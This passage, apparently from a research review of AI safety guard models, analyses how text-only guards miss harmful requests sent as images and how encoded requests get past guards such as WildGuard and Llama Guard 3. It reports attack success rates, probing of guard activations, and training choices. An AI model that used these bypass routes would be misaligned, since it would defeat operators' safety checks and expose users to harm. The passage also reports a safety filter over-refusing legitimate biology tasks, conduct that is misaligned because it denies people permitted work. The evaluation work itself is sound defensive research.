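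An evaluator needs to know how a guard is built before concluding that it cannot process images. Zhang and colleagues ran WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 themselves and knew that neither accepts images. They do not claim this about guards hosted by another company, because an outsider cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether an image never reached the guard or reached it and had no effect. The result also would not apply to a system that extracts the text from an image and passes it to the guard.

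### Who produced the refusals

A blind guard is easy to overlook in published results because the target often refuses by itself. When the requests were sent as images with InternVL3 as the target, the system with GuardReasoner-VL refused all 100 and a system with a text-only guard refused 91. From these totals, both systems look fairly safe, with the first slightly better. But GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of its system's 100 refusals, while all 91 refusals in the other system came from InternVL3 and none from the guard.

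The guard share makes this difference visible. Because a block takes the place of the target's reply, no request can count both as a guard block and as a refusal by the target, and the two counts can be added. With *B* for the guard's blocks and *R* for the target's own refusals among the requests that the guard let through,

$$\text{guard share} = \frac{B}{B + R}$$

Researchers get *B* by searching the stored responses for the fixed refusal text, and *R* by having a judge sort the rest. The search must match that text exactly, because a search for similar wording would also pick up the target's own refusals. Researchers don't need to query the target again, so they can also calculate the share for old experiments if they kept the responses.

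For a case in which both components contribute, Zhang and colleagues put WildGuard in front of InternVL3 and Pixtral and sent encoded requests as text. They used two encodings, here called A and B. WildGuard received the encoded text just as an attacker would send it. With InternVL3 and encoding A, it blocked 28 of 100 requests, and InternVL3 refused another 34:

$$\frac{28}{28 + 34} = 45\%$$

| Target and encoding | Guard blocks | Target refusals | Guard share | Attack success without guard | With guard |
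|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, A | 28 | 34 | 45% | 57% | 48% |
| InternVL3, B | 30 | 44 | 41% | 39% | 25% |
| Pixtral, A | 28 | 35 | 44% | 60% | 44% |
| Pixtral, B | 30 | 43 | 41% | 51% | 31% |

These results are the 45% in the paper's title and the figures near it. The 0% comes from the image arm, and the 99% comes from a test in which the guard received the plain request behind the encoded one. Zhang and colleagues devised this analysis only after collecting the data, so they registered two predictions and checked them on 20 further sets of responses, where both held. When they repeated the encoded tests, WildGuard again blocked 28 to 30 requests and the targets refused 33 to 45.

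They conclude from the table that the guard produced fewer than half of the refusals credited to it. For encoding A, this conclusion depends on whether responses that refuse and then partly answer count as refusals. The judge that scored harm also rated 13 of InternVL3's 34 refusals as harmful. Excluding those 13 raises the guard's share to 28/(28 + 21), or 57%. For Pixtral with encoding A, the guard's share also rises to 57%. Encoding B has fewer mixed responses, and the guard's shares stay below half, at 43% and 45%.

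The count of the target's refusals is also the less reliable half of the formula for a second reason. InternVL3 refused 75 of the 100 pictures with no guard, but 91 behind a text-only guard that blocked nothing. Such a guard passes every item on unchanged, so it cannot make the target more cautious. The extra 16 refusals must come from variation between runs or from how the judge classified the replies, a step that counting the guard's blocks doesn't require. The judge's classification is the more likely cause, because attack success was nearly the same with and without the guard.

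### When the gap causes harm

How much harm a guard's blindness allows depends on the target, because blocking a request that the target would refuse anyway prevents no harm. Even a guard that blocks everything can lower the attack success rate only by the target's success rate without a guard, which may be high or low.

Zhang and colleagues measured attack success for all three targets in both arms, with and without each guard (in % of 100 requests):

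| Target | Sent as | No guard | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 | GuardReasoner-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | text | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL | image | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| InternVL3 | text | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| InternVL3 | image | 8 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Pixtral | text | 45 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Pixtral | image | 60 | 59 | 61 | 2 |

WildGuard's inability to read pictures makes little difference for InternVL3, because the unguarded model gives a harmful answer to only 8 of the 100 pictures. Pixtral answers far more of these requests. WildGuard lowers Pixtral's attack success rate from 45% to 0% when the requests are sent as text, but only from 60% to 59% when they are sent as pictures. That one-point drop is not a benefit of the guard, because the text-only guards passed on every picture unchanged. The differences of one or two points, in either direction, between their columns and the "no guard"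 column indicate how much the results vary by chance.

An operator who chose WildGuard while using InternVL3 might never notice the problem. If the operator then switched to Pixtral, perhaps because it was cheaper or refused fewer ordinary requests, the attack success rate on images would rise from 7% to 59% with the same guard.

The "no guard" column also shows that the target itself behaves differently when a request moves into a picture. Pixtral's unguarded attack success is 15 points higher for pictures than for text. Someone who tested only the guarded system would see attack success rise from 0% for text to 59% for pictures and might blame the guard for all 59 points. With baselines for both arms, the rise can be split:

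$$59 - 0 = \underbrace{(60 - 45)}_{\text{target}} + \underbrace{(45 - 1)}_{\text{guard}} = 15 + 44$$

WildGuard lowers attack success by 45 points on text and appears to lower it by 1 point on images, a difference of 44 points.

Others have found a similar shift in unguarded models. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) moved complete harmful instructions from text into images and found that attack success rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points across several models and 13 harm scenarios. But when Zhang and colleagues left encoded requests in the text field of four commercial models and added a picture of the same text, the change in attack success ranged from −13 to +4 points. Because the direction of the effect varies, an evaluator has to measure the unguarded target in each channel rather than apply a standard correction.

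Llama Guard 3's results on text show that a guard can block most requests and still have little effect on attack success. It blocked 81 of the 100 text requests, yet InternVL3's attack success was 5% both with and without it. If the same five requests succeeded both times, all five were among the 19 that the guard missed. The chance of this would have been about 1 in 6,500 if the guard's misses were unrelated to which requests InternVL3 answered. Five requests is a very small sample, but the guards in Karne's much larger test also tended to miss the requests that the target answered. The Pixtral results show no sign of this pattern. The guard prevented 36 of 45 harmful answers, or 80%, which is close to the 81% of requests it blocked overall.

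### Refusals emitted and harm prevented

An operator might object that the guard share doesn't matter, because the operator is responsible for the whole system. If InternVL3 refuses nearly every harmful picture by itself, users are as safe as they would be if the guard had blocked those pictures.

Zhang and colleagues accept much of this. They state that the share apportions a system's refusals and does not measure the harm the system prevents. They also state that a system whose guard contributes nothing may still be safe because of the target's own training. They claim only that such a system's safety cannot be credited to the guard.

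Their figures show why the distinction is needed. When the requests were plain text, WildGuard blocked all of them and had a 100% share with both InternVL3 and Pixtral, but this lowered attack success by 5 points for InternVL3 and 45 for Pixtral. InternVL3 refuses 96 of the 100 text requests without a guard, so most of WildGuard's blocks there prevented nothing. In the tests with encoded requests, the highest share (45%) came with the smallest reduction in attack success (9 points, not statistically significant), while the largest reduction (20 points) came with a share of 41%.

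The objection is therefore correct that the share does not measure the guard's benefit. That benefit is the difference in attack success between the guarded and unguarded system on the same requests. Measuring it requires running the target again without the guard, and many published evaluations of complete systems report only a total. The share needs no extra run, and a share of zero shows that the guard prevented nothing, because it blocked nothing. A high share is harder to interpret without the unguarded baseline, and the guard's accuracy alone cannot replace that baseline. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, cut the miss rate of a filter for AI agents' actions from 13.9% to 11.1% by adding rules, but the extra rules caught nothing that a group of three AI judges had missed.

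Knowing the source of a refusal is also useful when the refusal is a mistake. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 legitimate biology tasks adapted from published research and counted blocks by the provider's safety filter separately from refusals by the model. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the attempts and the model itself refused another 4%, so the filter accounted for 91% of the refusals. The model might also have refused some of the blocked tasks if it had received them. But a developer who wanted to reduce these refusals would have to start with the filter, because retraining the model alone could recover at most 4% of the attempts.

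## Checking whether the guard recovered the content it let through

A guard's miss on an encoded request sent as text is harder to explain than a text-only guard's miss on a picture, because the guard did receive the encoded request. One test is to decode the request and see whether the block rate rises, as was done with DecipherGuard's decoder and by Zhang and colleagues in *Blind, Not Weak*. A rise shows that plain wording helps, but not how much of the request the guard had already recovered from the encoded version. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence of that recovery in the guard's internal activations.

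### Two explanations for one miss

When a guard passes an encoded harmful request, either it never internally recovered the harmful content, or it recovered the content and still output "safe". The attack success rate counts both cases the same way.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the two cases need different fixes. If the guard recovered the content, more training on requests labelled safe or unsafe can teach it to use that content. If it did not, they expect such training to fail, because the activations lack the information a better decision rule would need. This is an inference, since they did not retrain either guard.

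The pessimistic half of the inference is open to doubt. It would hold if training changed only the final step from activations to verdict, but fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the model, including the layers that would have to decode the request. Training could in principle help because the guard does receive the encoded request, whereas a text-only guard never receives a picture. Fine-tuning DecipherGuard on verdict labels alone greatly raised its block rate on encoded requests, even without the decoder. But the guard may have learned to block the encodings without decoding them, so the result doesn't refute the inference.

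### A probe fitted on plain text

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. If the harmless requests were on other topics, a probe could score well by recognising the topic. The researchers encoded all 200 requests in 19 ways.

Both guards split text into short pieces called tokens and process them through 32 layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to separate harmful from harmless requests in plain language. They then applied the same weights to the activations from the encoded requests. If the probe still separates harmful from harmless, the guard has probably recovered some of the content. A new probe fitted on the encoded requests would score higher,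 but it would be weaker evidence of recovery because it could use any difference between the harmful and harmless encoded text.

Zhang and colleagues took readings in 32 layers at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had found that chat models represent harmfulness mainly at the end of the request and the decision to refuse mainly at the end of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues report the highest AUROC from the 64 combinations of layer and position.

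The verdict comes from the same run. The researchers compare the probabilities that the guard assigns to its "safe" and "unsafe" labels, so they need neither random sampling nor a judge. They must read these probabilities at the position where the verdict appears. One guard outputs two line breaks before its verdict, and an early version of the experiment read the probabilities too soon, which gave that guard a block rate of zero even though it blocks almost everything. The researchers now check that the two labels together account for nearly all the probability at the position they read.

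### Four outcomes and a missing reading

To classify individual requests, Zhang and colleagues set a threshold on the probe's score. A request counts as recovered if it scores higher than 75% of the harmless requests in the same encoding. Together with the verdict, this gives four outcomes:

| Probe reading | Guard blocks | Guard passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content found | blocked on content | recovered but not blocked |
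| No harmful content found | blocked without recovery | never recovered |
| Probe not reliable for this encoding | unmeasured | unmeasured |

The bottom row matters because a negative probe result is weak evidence that the content is absent. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), it shows only that a linear probe cannot read the property at the chosen place. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe to detect malicious prompts from the last token of the user's message, then added about three typos to each message. The typos left the meaning intact, but with false alarms limited to 1%, the hit rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Most of the loss disappeared when they added a short fixed text after the message and took the reading there, a few tokens later. A guard may likewise hold the content of an encoded request in a place or form that the probe does not cover. If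 Zhang and colleagues had counted every unreliable reading as "never recovered", they would have reported failures they had not observed.

### What each control removed

A positive probe result can also be misleading. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on malicious and harmless requests, then replaced the harmful part of each malicious request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. The probes still labelled between 63% and 92% of these harmless rewrites as malicious, depending on the model and dataset, because they had learned to detect phrasing more than harmful content.

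Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a series of tests to decide which encodings they could trust the probe on. Each row of the table adds a requirement to the row above and shows how many of the 19 encodings meet all the requirements up to that point.

| Requirement | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation test | 17 | 12 |
| Length-matched permutation test | 6 | 7 |
| Floor from undecodable encodings | 4 | 4 |
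| Held-out items | 3 | 4 |

The ordinary permutation test checks whether the probe beats chance. The researchers shuffle the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among the encoded requests 200 times, and each time record the highest AUROC among the 64 places. An encoding passes if fewer than 5% of the shuffles do as well as the real labels. Because each shuffle also takes the best of 64, the test accounts for the researchers choosing the best place for the real labels.

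Most of the encodings that passed were false positives. Zhang and colleagues asked each guard's base model, the general-purpose model the guard was built from, to write out the encoded requests in plain language. Llama Guard's base model could not decode any requests in 12 of the 19 encodings, and WildGuard's could not decode any in 14. If a guard cannot decode what its base model cannot, Llama Guard could have recovered requests in at most 7 encodings and WildGuard in at most 5. On that assumption, at least 10 of Llama Guard's 17 passes and 7 of WildGuard's 12 were false positives.

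Length explains many of them. The harmful requests average 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and longer requests stay longer after encoding. Classifying by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.654. In the length-matched test, the researchers shuffled labels only among requests of similar length, so the shuffled data kept the link between length and harm. A probe that uses only length would therefore do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. This test left 6 encodings for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard. Of these, 1 for Llama Guard and 3 for WildGuard were still undecodable.

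The remaining error for Llama Guard was the most striking result of the first analysis. In one encoding, the guard seemed to recover the content of 77 of 100 harmful requests but blocked none of them. Its base model could not decode that encoding at all. WildGuard had three similar cases, with apparent recovery rates of 76, 69 and 66 per 100 and no blocks. Zhang and colleagues warn that in this kind of study, a false positive and the most publishable finding would both show a high recovery rate and a block rate of exactly zero.

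To remove such cases, they required the probe's AUROC on an encoding to be at least two standard deviations above its mean AUROC on all the undecodable encodings, where there should be nothing to find. The idea comes from control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* and built so that a probe could succeed only by learning the task itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes their measure, selectivity, as the probe's performance on the real task minus its performance on the control task.

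The floor left four encodings for each guard. It removed every undecodable encoding, but this is not independent evidence that the floor works, because those encodings define it. The choice of two standard deviations is also a little arbitrary. For Llama Guard, the results stay the same for any multiplier between 2.11 and 3.44, but the researchers used 2.0, which is outside that range. At 2.0, one of the undecodable encodings would pass the floor it helps define if the software had not already excluded it.

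The fourth control addresses memorisation. The probe had trained on the plain version of every request it later scored in encoded form, so it could succeed by recognising requests from its training data. In each of 200 repetitions, Zhang and colleagues split the requests in half at random, fitted the probe on the plain versions of one half and tested it on the encoded versions of the other. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

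The floor could not have revealed this error because the researchers had calibrated it on undecodable encodings, where having seen an item in training raises the AUROC least. The increase on those encodings was at most 0.048, since the guard's activations retain too little of the request for the probe to identify it. For seven of the readings on decodable encodings, the increase was between 0.147 and 0.238.

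On held-out items, one more encoding failed the controls for Llama Guard, scoring 0.706 against a recalculated floor of 0.707. That gap alone would be too small to justify rejecting the encoding, but the score ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 across the random splits, so the data do not establish that it is above the floor. Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful requests in this encoding and WildGuard blocked none, but the probe cannot explain the difference because neither guard's probe result passes the controls.

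### Harmless text in the same template

All the controls so far concern the probe, but the block rate needs one too. An encoded request has different characters from a plain one and also comes in a template that describes it as encoded. A guard might block a request because of that description, whatever its content. Zhang and colleagues therefore put harmless plain text in the same template and counted how often the guards blocked it.

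The design comes from *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), which examined probes that are supposed to detect whether a model is being tested. Devbunova rewrote ordinary user requests in the format of benchmark questions, and a standard probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. When the probe's training data included ordinary requests and benchmark questions in both formats, the error fell to 7.2%.

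The wrapper test overturned the largest remaining result, in which WildGuard had appeared to recover 56 of 100 harmful requests from one encoding and let them through. WildGuard blocked 25 of the encoded harmful requests but 44 of 100 harmless plain requests placed in the template. Because it blocked harmless text more often than the attack, Zhang and colleagues concluded that there was no basis for counting the 56 as failures to act on recovered content.

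However, the template did not cause the false alarms, since WildGuard blocked 45 of the same harmless requests without it. The paper's figures also imply that WildGuard blocked only 5 of the harmless requests when they were encoded too, compared with 25 of the harmful ones, so its blocks in this encoding were not just a reaction to the format. Dropping the result was still reasonable because the probe's AUROC had exceeded the floor by only 0.004. For the remaining encodings, the template had little effect on how well the guards separated harmful from harmless text. In five of the six combinations of guard and encoding, the 95% interval for the effect includes zero.

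### What survived

Three encodings, called P, Q and R here, passed every control for both guards. R leaves the request's words intact, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a control rather than a finding. The table gives counts per 100 harmful requests, with the range across random splits in brackets.

| Guard | Encoding | Blocked | Recovered but not blocked, items seen in training | The same, items held out |
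|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | P | 83 | 17 | 8.1 (2–16) |
| Llama Guard 3 | Q | 92 | 7 | 3.3 (0–8) |
| Llama Guard 3 | R | 65 | 8 | 5.0 (0–14) |
| WildGuard | P | 71 | 23 | 6.8 (2–14) |
| WildGuard | Q | 75 | 23 | 4.1 (0–10) |
| WildGuard | R | 73 | 9 | 2.7 (0–8) |

The range excludes zero only for P, so the paper's main finding is that the guards recovered the content of about 8 and 7 of 100 requests in this encoding and still let them through. Before the researchers held out items, the probe had marked all 17 of Llama Guard's misses in P as recovered.

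Even the figures of 8 and 7 may be too generous. The threshold lets 25% of harmless requests count as "recovered" by construction. If the probe could not tell the missed harmful requests from harmless ones, it would still mark about a quarter of them. Llama Guard missed 17 requests in encoding P and WildGuard missed 29, so the counts to expect from such a probe are

$$0.25 \times 17 \approx 4.3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.25 \times 29 \approx 7.3$$

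WildGuard's 6.8 is no higher than this. Llama Guard's 8.1 is about twice the expected count of 4.3, but its range includes that count. In four of the six rows, the observed count is below a quarter of the misses.

Zhang and colleagues read their counts as lower bounds, because a probe that was not trained on the items will miss some content that the guard did recover. They found that stricter thresholds reduced every count but none to zero, though they ran the held-out version only at the 25% threshold. The evidence that harmful content is present is fairly good across all 100 requests in P, but much weaker for the requests that got through, since the blocked requests may account for most of the probe's success. Comparing the scores of only the requests that got through with those of the harmless requests would address this directly.

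The opposite outcome, blocking a request without recovering its content, would indicate that the guard reacts to how an encoding looks. Zhang and colleagues found at most 1 such case per 100 in the six combinations above, but they used a probe trained on the same items and a lenient threshold that half of the harmless requests exceed. With held-out items and the stricter threshold, the figure is between 7 and 26 per 100, so the probe results don't settle whether the guard reacts to the encoding's appearance.

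The block rates are more informative here. In encoding P, Llama Guard blocked 83 harmful requests and 29 harmless ones, and WildGuard blocked 71 and 23. A guard that reacted only to the format would block both kinds about equally often. Length can't explain the gaps of 54 and 48 points, because Zhang and colleagues calculated that a rule that blocks the longest or the shortest requests, and as many in total as the guard did, could produce a gap of at most 22 points. The guards must therefore have responded to something in the content of many of these requests.

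The study provides little evidence about the encodings that most often got past the guards. For 14 of the 19 encodings, neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests, and the probe did not pass the controls for any of those 14. The guards may have recovered nothing in these cases, but the experiment did not measure that. The results also come from only two guards and a single set of English requests.

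### Information that does not reach the verdict

*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) reports a larger gap between guards' internal representations and their outputs, in records of AI agents using software tools. The researchers compared pairs of records with identical messages and an identical final action. In one record of each pair, the description of the tool being called lacked some information, which made the call unsafe. The outputs of three guards scored the unsafe record higher in no more than half of the pairs, which is no better than chance. A direction in the guards' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. When the researchers made the same edit to the description of a tool that the agent never called, the direction's accuracy was close to chance, so it was not just detecting an edited description.

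This is stronger evidence than the counts for encoding P, but it concerns a slightly different question. Jiao and Anderson estimated their direction from other pairs of the same kind, whereas Zhang and colleagues transferred a probe from plain text. The activations contain enough information to tell the records apart, but the guard may not represent one of them as harmful. In the general-purpose models Jiao and Anderson examined, the direction for unsafe tool use was also almost at right angles to the direction for openly harmful content, so a probe fitted on harmful wording could miss unsafe tool use entirely, even in a model that represents it clearly.

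Their training results support the optimistic half of Zhang and colleagues' inference. Jiao and Anderson left all the weights of a general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B, unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its activations. Its F1, averaged over six benchmarks, was 86.2, against 84.2 when they fine-tuned the whole model on the same data. If the information is already there, learning to use it may be enough. (The classifier's average fell to 65.7 on benchmarks left out of its training, so what it learned was partly specific to each benchmark.)

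### What ablation would settle

A probe shows that information is present, not that the guard uses it. Zhang and colleagues name ablation as the next experiment: remove the probe's direction from the activations while the guard processes a request, and see whether the verdict changes. If *h* is the list of activations and *w* the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the guard continues with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

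In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small models on simple tracking tasks, such as whether a string of digits has so far contained an odd or even number of ones, and then removed the direction that a probe had found. A new probe fitted on what was left did just as well. In one typical case, its accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 98.7% before the removal. A model can represent the same fact in several directions, so if the guard's verdict stayed the same after one direction was removed, that would not show that the guard ignores the content.

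Jiang's alternative is to remove a direction, fit a new probe, remove that probe's direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance or a preset limit is reached. Jiang then compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. On two of the tasks, the models had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when a single direction was removed. When the whole set was removed, they lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, compared with less than 4% for random directions.

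Running the full procedure on a guard could show whether the content it recovers causes its blocks. If so, ablation should reduce Llama Guard's 83 blocks in encoding P towards the 29 it makes on harmless requests, and removing random directions should have little effect. But ablation would reveal little about the 17 requests the guard missed, because it already labels them "safe". For those, researchers would have to strengthen the harm signal and see whether the guard then blocks them.

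Karne tried an intervention of this type on Qwen3Guard with plain-language requests. The guard flagged 26% of the indirectly worded requests that the target would answer. Karne then added the average difference between indirect and blunt wordings to the activations, without changing the text, and the guard flagged all of them. With the harm direction removed from the added signal, the guard still flagged 85%, and a signal computed entirely from harmless requests raised the rate to 96%. Random directions had no effect. The guard was therefore responding largely to bluntness. A researcher who strengthens a signal labelled "harm" and sees the verdict change could easily be changing something else that tends to accompany harm.

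### What retraining would settle

Retraining the guard would test the claim about repairs. A developer would fine-tune it on harmful and harmless requests in several encodings, some where the probe finds content and some where the base model can decode nothing, and then repeat the whole measurement with a new probe fitted on plain text. If Zhang and colleagues' argument is right, the block rate on harmful requests will rise only in the encodings where the guard already recovered the content. If it also rises in the others while harmless requests in those encodings still pass, the guard has learned to distinguish content it could not use before, and the argument is wrong. If the guard also starts blocking the harmless requests, it has only learned to recognise the encoding.

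The closest experiment is again Karne's, though it tests indirect wording rather than encodings. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on verdict labels and measured the harm direction inside it before and after. Before retraining, 13% of the indirectly worded requests that the target answers exceeded the threshold on this internal measure. After training on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, 95% did, and the guard flagged 95%. In another version, Karne penalised changes to the guard's scores on harmless text. That guard also flagged 95%, but 69% exceeded the internal threshold. Verdict training can thus change both what a guard represents and how it acts on that representation, in proportions that depend on the training method.

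Zhao and colleagues observed the reverse in chat models. Fine-tuning made the models accept harmful instructions, while their internal reading of harmfulness hardly changed.

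## Experiments that change only the guard's training

Karne retrained Qwen3Guard without changing its input. Several other experiments also keep the input the same, or nearly the same, and vary one part of the training. Once a guard can take the payload as input, these experiments can help a developer decide whether to train it on written reasons or on labels alone, how much data to use, and whether to update all its weights.

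### Reasons or labels alone

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on WildGuardMix, the dataset developed for WildGuard. They trained one copy to output only the labels and the other to write out its reasoning before the labels. To produce the reasoning for the training set, they gave DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, each item with its correct label and had it explain why the label applied.

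Across nine safety tests, the label-only guard averaged an F1 of 83.2 and the reasoning guard averaged 84.1. The whole gain came from two tests, where the reasoning guard scored 6.9 and 5.9 points higher. It averaged 0.7 points lower on the other seven. Each average comes from repeated answers by the same trained guard, so it does not show how much results would vary between training runs. When Sreedhar and colleagues trained reasoning guards on four random samples of 5,000 examples, the standard deviation between the guards was 0.5 points, which makes a gain of 0.9 hard to distinguish from chance. The gain was larger, 3.3 points, on tests that give the guard a custom policy, such as a ban on financial advice.

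A reasoning guard has different weights from a label-only guard, and it also writes several hundred more words before its verdict. Either difference could help. To separate them, Sreedhar and colleagues trained another guard on reasoning for half the examples and on labels alone for the other half. A marker in the prompt selected the mode, so they could test the same weights with and without written reasoning.

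| Training | Output at test time | Safety tests (F1) | Custom policies (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | labels | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Half labels, half reasoning | labels | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Half labels, half reasoning | reasoning, then labels | 84.6 | 86.8 |
| Reasoning | reasoning, then labels | 84.1 | 87.8 |

On the safety tests, the mixed training added 1.5 points, and writing out the reasoning added nothing. On custom policies, the training added 1.0 point and the written reasoning another 1.3. An operator with a fixed policy could therefore leave out the reasoning to save time, since full reasoning made each check take 171% longer.

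The results differed with a smaller base model, Gemma 3 4B. The mixed training added 0.9 points on the safety tests, and the written reasoning added another 1.4. On custom policies, the advantage of reasoning shrank to 0.3 points, with the reasoning guard scoring 83.4 and the label-only guard 83.1. The paper says the Gemma results confirm that reasoning helps most on custom policies, but its averages show a larger gain on the safety tests.

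### How much data the gain needs

Sreedhar and colleagues also trained reasoning guards on random subsets of the training data. Average F1 rose from 74.6 with 500 examples to 78.0 with 1,000, 82.8 with 2,500 and 84.0 with 5,000. The full set of about 87,000 examples gave 84.1, so gains levelled off at around 5,000.

Much of this rise may come from longer training rather than more data. Each guard made five passes through its subset, so the one with 500 examples processed 2,500 in total, while the one with 5,000 processed 25,000. In a separate experiment, a guard trained on 500 examples for 50 passes, also 25,000 in total, reached an F1 of 82.8. Repeating the small set thus recovered 8.2 of the 9.4 points gained between 500 and 5,000 examples, and the other 1.2 came with more distinct examples.

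The paper concludes that reasoning guards need much less data than label-only guards. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the researchers trained only reasoning guards on the subsets. A label-only guard's performance might level off at 5,000 examples too.

### A larger gain and a weaker baseline

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger benefit from reasoning in *GuardReasoner*, the text-only predecessor of GuardReasoner-VL. They trained Llama models of three sizes on each of three training sets: labels from WildGuard's training set, labels from a mix of four datasets, and the same mix with reasoning written by GPT-4o. The table gives the average F1 over three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

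| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, WildGuard data | 74.32 | 73.61 | 78.89 |
| Labels, four datasets | 74.71 | 72.74 | 67.48 |
| Reasoning, four datasets | 81.01 | 81.94 | 83.34 |

A further training stage on difficult items added less than one point at each size.

Liu and colleagues conclude that mixing datasets made little difference, and they credit reasoning with a gain of 6.30 points on the 1B model. That gain is doubtful because the three task scores for the label-only mix (70.74, 77.99 and 68.10) average 72.28, not the reported 74.71. At least one of these four reported numbers must be wrong. If it is the average, the gain is 8.73 points.

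The conclusion about mixing also does not hold for the 8B model, which lost 11.41 points when other datasets were added to the WildGuard data. Nearly all of this loss came from refusal detection, where F1 fell from 87.65 to 56.57, possibly because the added datasets labelled harm but not refusals. Reasoning therefore appears to improve the 8B model by 15.86 points over training on the mix, but by only 4.45 over training on the WildGuard data alone.

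Even 4.45 points may overstate the gain from reasoning. WildGuard, which the Allen Institute trained on labels from the same WildGuard data, averages 81.96 on these tests, 3 points above the label-only 8B baseline. WildGuard has a different base model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training, but it shows that a guard trained on labels can score higher than the baseline. The reasoning model scores only 1.4 points higher than WildGuard, which is close to the 0.9-point difference that Sreedhar and colleagues found.

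The reasoning guards also differed from the label-only mix in other ways:

- **Teacher.** GPT-4o explained each label, so the training data contained information from a stronger model as well as the labels. Neither study tests reasoning without a stronger teacher.
- **Output length.** The 8B reasoning guard wrote 260 tokens per query, compared with 17 for the label-only guard, and took 36 milliseconds instead of 14. Length alone is an unlikely cause of the gain, because Sreedhar and colleagues shortened their reasoning from about 300 tokens to 15 and the average F1 on safety tests stayed at 84.1.
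- **Compute.** Training the 8B model on reasoning took 25.2 GPU hours, compared with 21.3 for labels. For the 1B model it took slightly less time than training on labels, and reasoning still came out well ahead, so extra compute does not explain the gain either.

### LoRA, full fine-tuning and the form of the answer

DecipherGuard's gain from LoRA was relative to no fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether updating every weight would have worked better. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on guards with 400 million parameters. The base models were an encoder, which classifies text but cannot write sentences, and a decoder, which generates text. Both had the same pretraining data and number of layers.

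The decoder gave its answer in one of three formats. In the first, a classification head, which is a small new layer, turned the final activations into scores for "safe" and "unsafe". In the second, the decoder generated the verdict as a word. In the third, it generated the verdict followed by a one-sentence reason, having learned to write reasons from examples by an 8-billion-parameter model. Alderete and colleagues trained each combination up to 15 times with different random seeds and measured balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on safe prompts and the accuracy on unsafe prompts.

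| Base model and format | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Full minus LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, head | 78.0% | 80.8% | +2.75 |
| Decoder, verdict | 78.7% | 81.3% | +2.65 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | 82.7% | 82.6% | −0.08 |
| Encoder, head | 82.6% | 84.6% | +2.06 |
| Encoder, head, tuned learning rates | 84.4% | 84.1% | −0.37 |

With learning rates taken from earlier work, full fine-tuning was more accurate than LoRA in both formats without a reason, and the two methods tied when the decoder also learned to write a reason. Learning to write the reason raised LoRA's accuracy by 4.0 points and full fine-tuning's by 1.3. The difference between these gains is 2.7 points, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 4.6. The advantage of full fine-tuning therefore depended on the format, but LoRA was not clearly better in any format.

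Full fine-tuning's lead may have come from the choice of learning rate, as the last row of the table suggests. Alderete and colleagues searched for the best rate for each method on the encoder, trying the same six multiples of the original rate for both. LoRA gained 1.9 points from its new rate, full fine-tuning lost 0.6, and the gap closed. They did not run this search on the decoder. But when they halved the rate for the LoRA decoder that generates only a verdict, it gained 1.7 points, so some of the 4.0 points credited to reasons may be due to a badly chosen rate.

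They also investigated why the reason helps. The decoder writes it after the verdict, so it cannot influence the verdict at test time, and any benefit must be in the weights. They retrained the LoRA decoder with substitutes in place of the real reasons:

| Text after the verdict in training | Accuracy | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% | 66.0% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% | 58.1% |
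| A reason for another prompt, any label | 80.3% | 44.3% |
| A reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 40.7% |
| The reason for this prompt | 82.7% | 29.1% |

The fixed sentence was as long as an average reason but did not improve accuracy, so length did not cause the gain. Reasons for other prompts produced 42% to 60% of the gain, so the rest depends on the reasons' prompt-specific content. The real reasons cut false alarms on OR-Bench by more than half and raised the share of its toxic prompts that the guard caught from 81.8% to 88.4%, so they did not simply make the guard more lenient.

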